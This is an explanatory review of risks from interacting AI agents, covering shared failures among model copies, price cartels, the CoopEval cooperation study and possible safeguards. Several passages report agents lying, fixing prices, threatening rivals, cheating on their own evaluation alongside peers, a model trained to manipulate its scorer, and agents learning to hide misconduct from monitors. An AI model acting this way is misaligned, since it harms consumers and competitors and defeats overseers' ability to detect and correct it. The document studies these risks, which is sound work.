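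In one Anthropic experiment, copies of its models had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

The queue also gave each agent a reason to send more requests when the others did, so a mixture of different models might have flooded it too. Anthropic reports no comparison with such a mixture. A clearer sign that agents behave alike comes from a software project in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop", although they gained nothing by matching.

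In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A player gains from a surprise defection only if the others are still cooperating, so copies that defect at the same moment lose that advantage.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Anderson is more worried, and argues that many agents could misbehave together if they read the same misleading text or work in the same faulty environment. He recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, which is less likely to share their weaknesses.

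### Why owners loosen their limits

Now suppose that two shops each pay an employee to approve every price change. If only one shop drops this review, its agent can react faster, and the shop gains $20 a day at the other's expense. But an agent without review has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making an error that costs its shop $5,000 and other people $25,000. On average, these errors cost the shop $5 a day and other people $25 a day. The table shows how each shop's daily profit changes, with shop A's change listed first.

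| | B keeps the review | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the review** | 0, 0 | −20, 15 |
| **A drops it** | 15, −20 | −5, −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both shops have dropped the review, neither is faster than the other, each loses $5 a day, and other people lose $50. By the earlier formula, the threat of retaliation can keep the reviews in place if δ is at least 15/20 = 0.75. But each shop would need to know whether its rival still had a person checking prices, which is hard to see from outside.

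Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act without human approval to have a competitive advantage, though they don't measure it. *Bridging the Gap* reports that researchers who study AI races largely agree that competition weakens safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and governments can make enforceable agreements to prevent this.

Sometimes an owner benefits because nobody can intervene. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. A threat is more believable when no person can call it off, but it is also more likely to be carried out by mistake.

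According to Anderson, Anthropic traced Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. He writes that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 still joined a price cartel and threatened rivals in Andon Labs' tests. It was more honest than its predecessor but lost far more money to fraudulent suppliers. If the change in training caused both differences, a developer would have to give up some protection against fraud to get a more honest agent.

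### Could competition end human control?

Some researchers fear that competition will give a few owners lasting power over everyone else. Hammond and colleagues describe how this could happen:

1. Stronger agents get better deals by persuading or exploiting weaker ones.
2. Owners with more money can buy stronger agents, for example by paying for more computing power each time an agent works on a problem.

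For the advantage to last, the winners must also be able to turn their gains into still stronger agents, and rivals and governments must be unable to stop them in time.

The negotiation experiments support the first step, at least for some pairs of models. The second step is less certain, because giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason barely changed its share of the surplus. None of the experiments described so far let agents use their profits to buy better models, so they can't show whether an early lead would grow.

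People could also lose control without any single owner winning. If agents that decide faster earn more, each owner has a reason to delegate more decisions. An owner who takes decisions back then falls behind, and eventually nobody can supervise their agents properly and still compete. This argument assumes that delegation stays profitable, that it is hard to reverse, and that owners cannot agree on limits. Hammond and colleagues cite several warnings of an eventual loss of control, including those by Critch and Russell and by Kulveit and colleagues.

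Control could also pass to a group of agents that nobody designed as a group. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that simple agents could accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. Anderson argues that the most ambitious agents will be the most likely to recruit others, because they need more help. He acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this, since the agents involved kept to a narrow goal related to their own evaluation.

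Those who expect rivalry between AI systems to act as a check argue that systems with different goals have reasons to expose and resist each other. Several proposed safety methods, in which one AI system oversees another, depend on this. Hammond and colleagues report that some researchers, including Drexler, consider it straightforward to stop such systems from colluding. Developers could restrict communication between the systems and could control their designs, training data and objectives.

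Very few experiments have tested whether oversight of this kind survives collusion, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents about manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and never when told that it was a person. Because the model had learned the trick from the documents, the experiment shows how an agent could attack its overseer but not how often ordinary models would.

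In the Hugging Face attack, some agents justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so more honest agents might have acted differently.

Competition protects better against concentrated power than against loss of human control over AI. A strong competitor can stop one owner from taking over a market. But it has no similar reason to stop all owners from delegating more to their AI systems, and the pressure to compete may be why they delegate more.

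### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether changing the rules of a game could make selfish agents cooperate. They presented the study at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It covers four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one, except that the player who named it gains $2 and the other loses $2
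- a public goods game for three players, in which contributions grow by half
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was told to maximize its own points. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of players three times when partners were fixed, and collected over 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection among the models.

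| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their past moves shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves also shown | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the games without a change, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

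A mediator is a program that players can ask to move for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could be programmed to cooperate if both players use it and to defect if only one does. A player would then never score lower by using it than by defecting, and two players who use it get 2 points each instead of the 1 they would each get if both defected.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. The defector keeps 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

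The agents had to design these mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied if they chose to use it. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts did better than mediation in the mixed population partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator. Mediation's lead of 0.11 over repetition is less certain, because the margins of error are about 0.08 for mediation and 0.14 for repetition.

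A contract can raise the total payoff while giving one side a persistent advantage. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too generous.

### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Changing partners cut the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.32, even though players could see how each new partner had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in this setting if the game is likely enough to continue, but constant defection can be one too. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50% to 100% of first moves. Later partners saw these defections and defected in response 80% to 100% of the time.

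The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Returning a favor never appeared in their written reasoning, and uncertainty about what other players intended appeared in 58% of it.

Records are also hard to interpret. Suppose A defects to punish B for cheating. If C later sees only that A defected, C may defect against A in turn. Showing C what B had done should prevent this, but the extra history lowered the average payoff further, to 0.23. In tests on the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds helped. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly.

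The two most successful rules also benefited from guarantees that real agents may lack, since the simulation enforced every contract and the mediator always did what it had promised. The vending businesses' truces collapsed partly because nobody enforced them, so binding contracts could have made their cartels more stable. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else. Competition law would forbid a contract to fix prices, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered the contract.

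### What else could reduce the risks

Most other measures have little direct evidence behind them.

| Measure | Evidence for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Instructions about conduct | Tested in simulations, with mixed results |
| Identity records for agents | Proposal only |
| Liability for the harm agents cause | Proposal only |
| Using different models | Indirect evidence only |
| Automatic pauses | Used on stock exchanges, but only a proposal for other AI agents |
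| Group tests before release | Used occasionally, with no evidence yet that they prevent harm |

Instructions can have a large effect. In one of the simulated crises, a short request to consider de-escalation eliminated nuclear strikes. But agents in some Emergence World towns committed hundreds of crimes even though the rules prohibited theft and arson. Tewolde and colleagues point out that instructions to cooperate also depend on owners choosing to give them. If cooperation costs an owner money, the owners whose agents most need such an instruction may be the least likely to give it.

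An agent with a permanent identity could build up a reputation instead of starting again under a new name. Hammond and colleagues think this would help agents trust each other. But CoopEval suggests identity is not enough, since its agents cooperated poorly even when they could see their partners' records. A permanent identity could still help investigators find the owner of an agent that has caused harm.

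Liability would change the owner's incentives instead. In the two-shop example, dropping human review is profitable because other people bear most of the cost of an error. If the shop had to pay the full $30,000, its expected cost would be $30 a day, more than the $20 it gains. Hammond and colleagues see two legal obstacles. A court may find that neither the developer nor the user could have foreseen the harm, and when several agents cause it together, the court also has to divide the responsibility.

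Mixing models should make identical mistakes less common. Differences between sellers also lowered prices in some of the pricing simulations. In the driving experiment, however, the models failed because they had learned different rules. Different models are therefore more useful as independent monitors than as drivers that must follow the same convention.

Hammond and colleagues propose pausing agents, or returning them to an earlier strategy, when their behavior crosses a set threshold. A rule that stopped sellers whenever a price doubled would have caught the Amazon spiral in about three days, but it would miss a cartel that raised the price of water slightly and kept it there.

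Allowing smaller price steps is one possible measure for markets where collusion is the main concern. Q-learning sellers settled on lower prices when they had more prices to choose from, but they received no extra training, so the larger choice may only have slowed their learning.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing agents together even if each has passed its tests alone. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before testers vary the prompts. Rival developers would also have to share models before release, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to discourage this. They suggest that governments could coordinate the tests.

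Even then, testers would not know which agents will meet. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself cause coordination problems, and a team leader is not always available when the agents belong to unrelated people. Anderson warns that if developers use the results to train a model to avoid whatever a monitor catches, while misconduct still earns high rewards, the model may learn to hide misconduct better.
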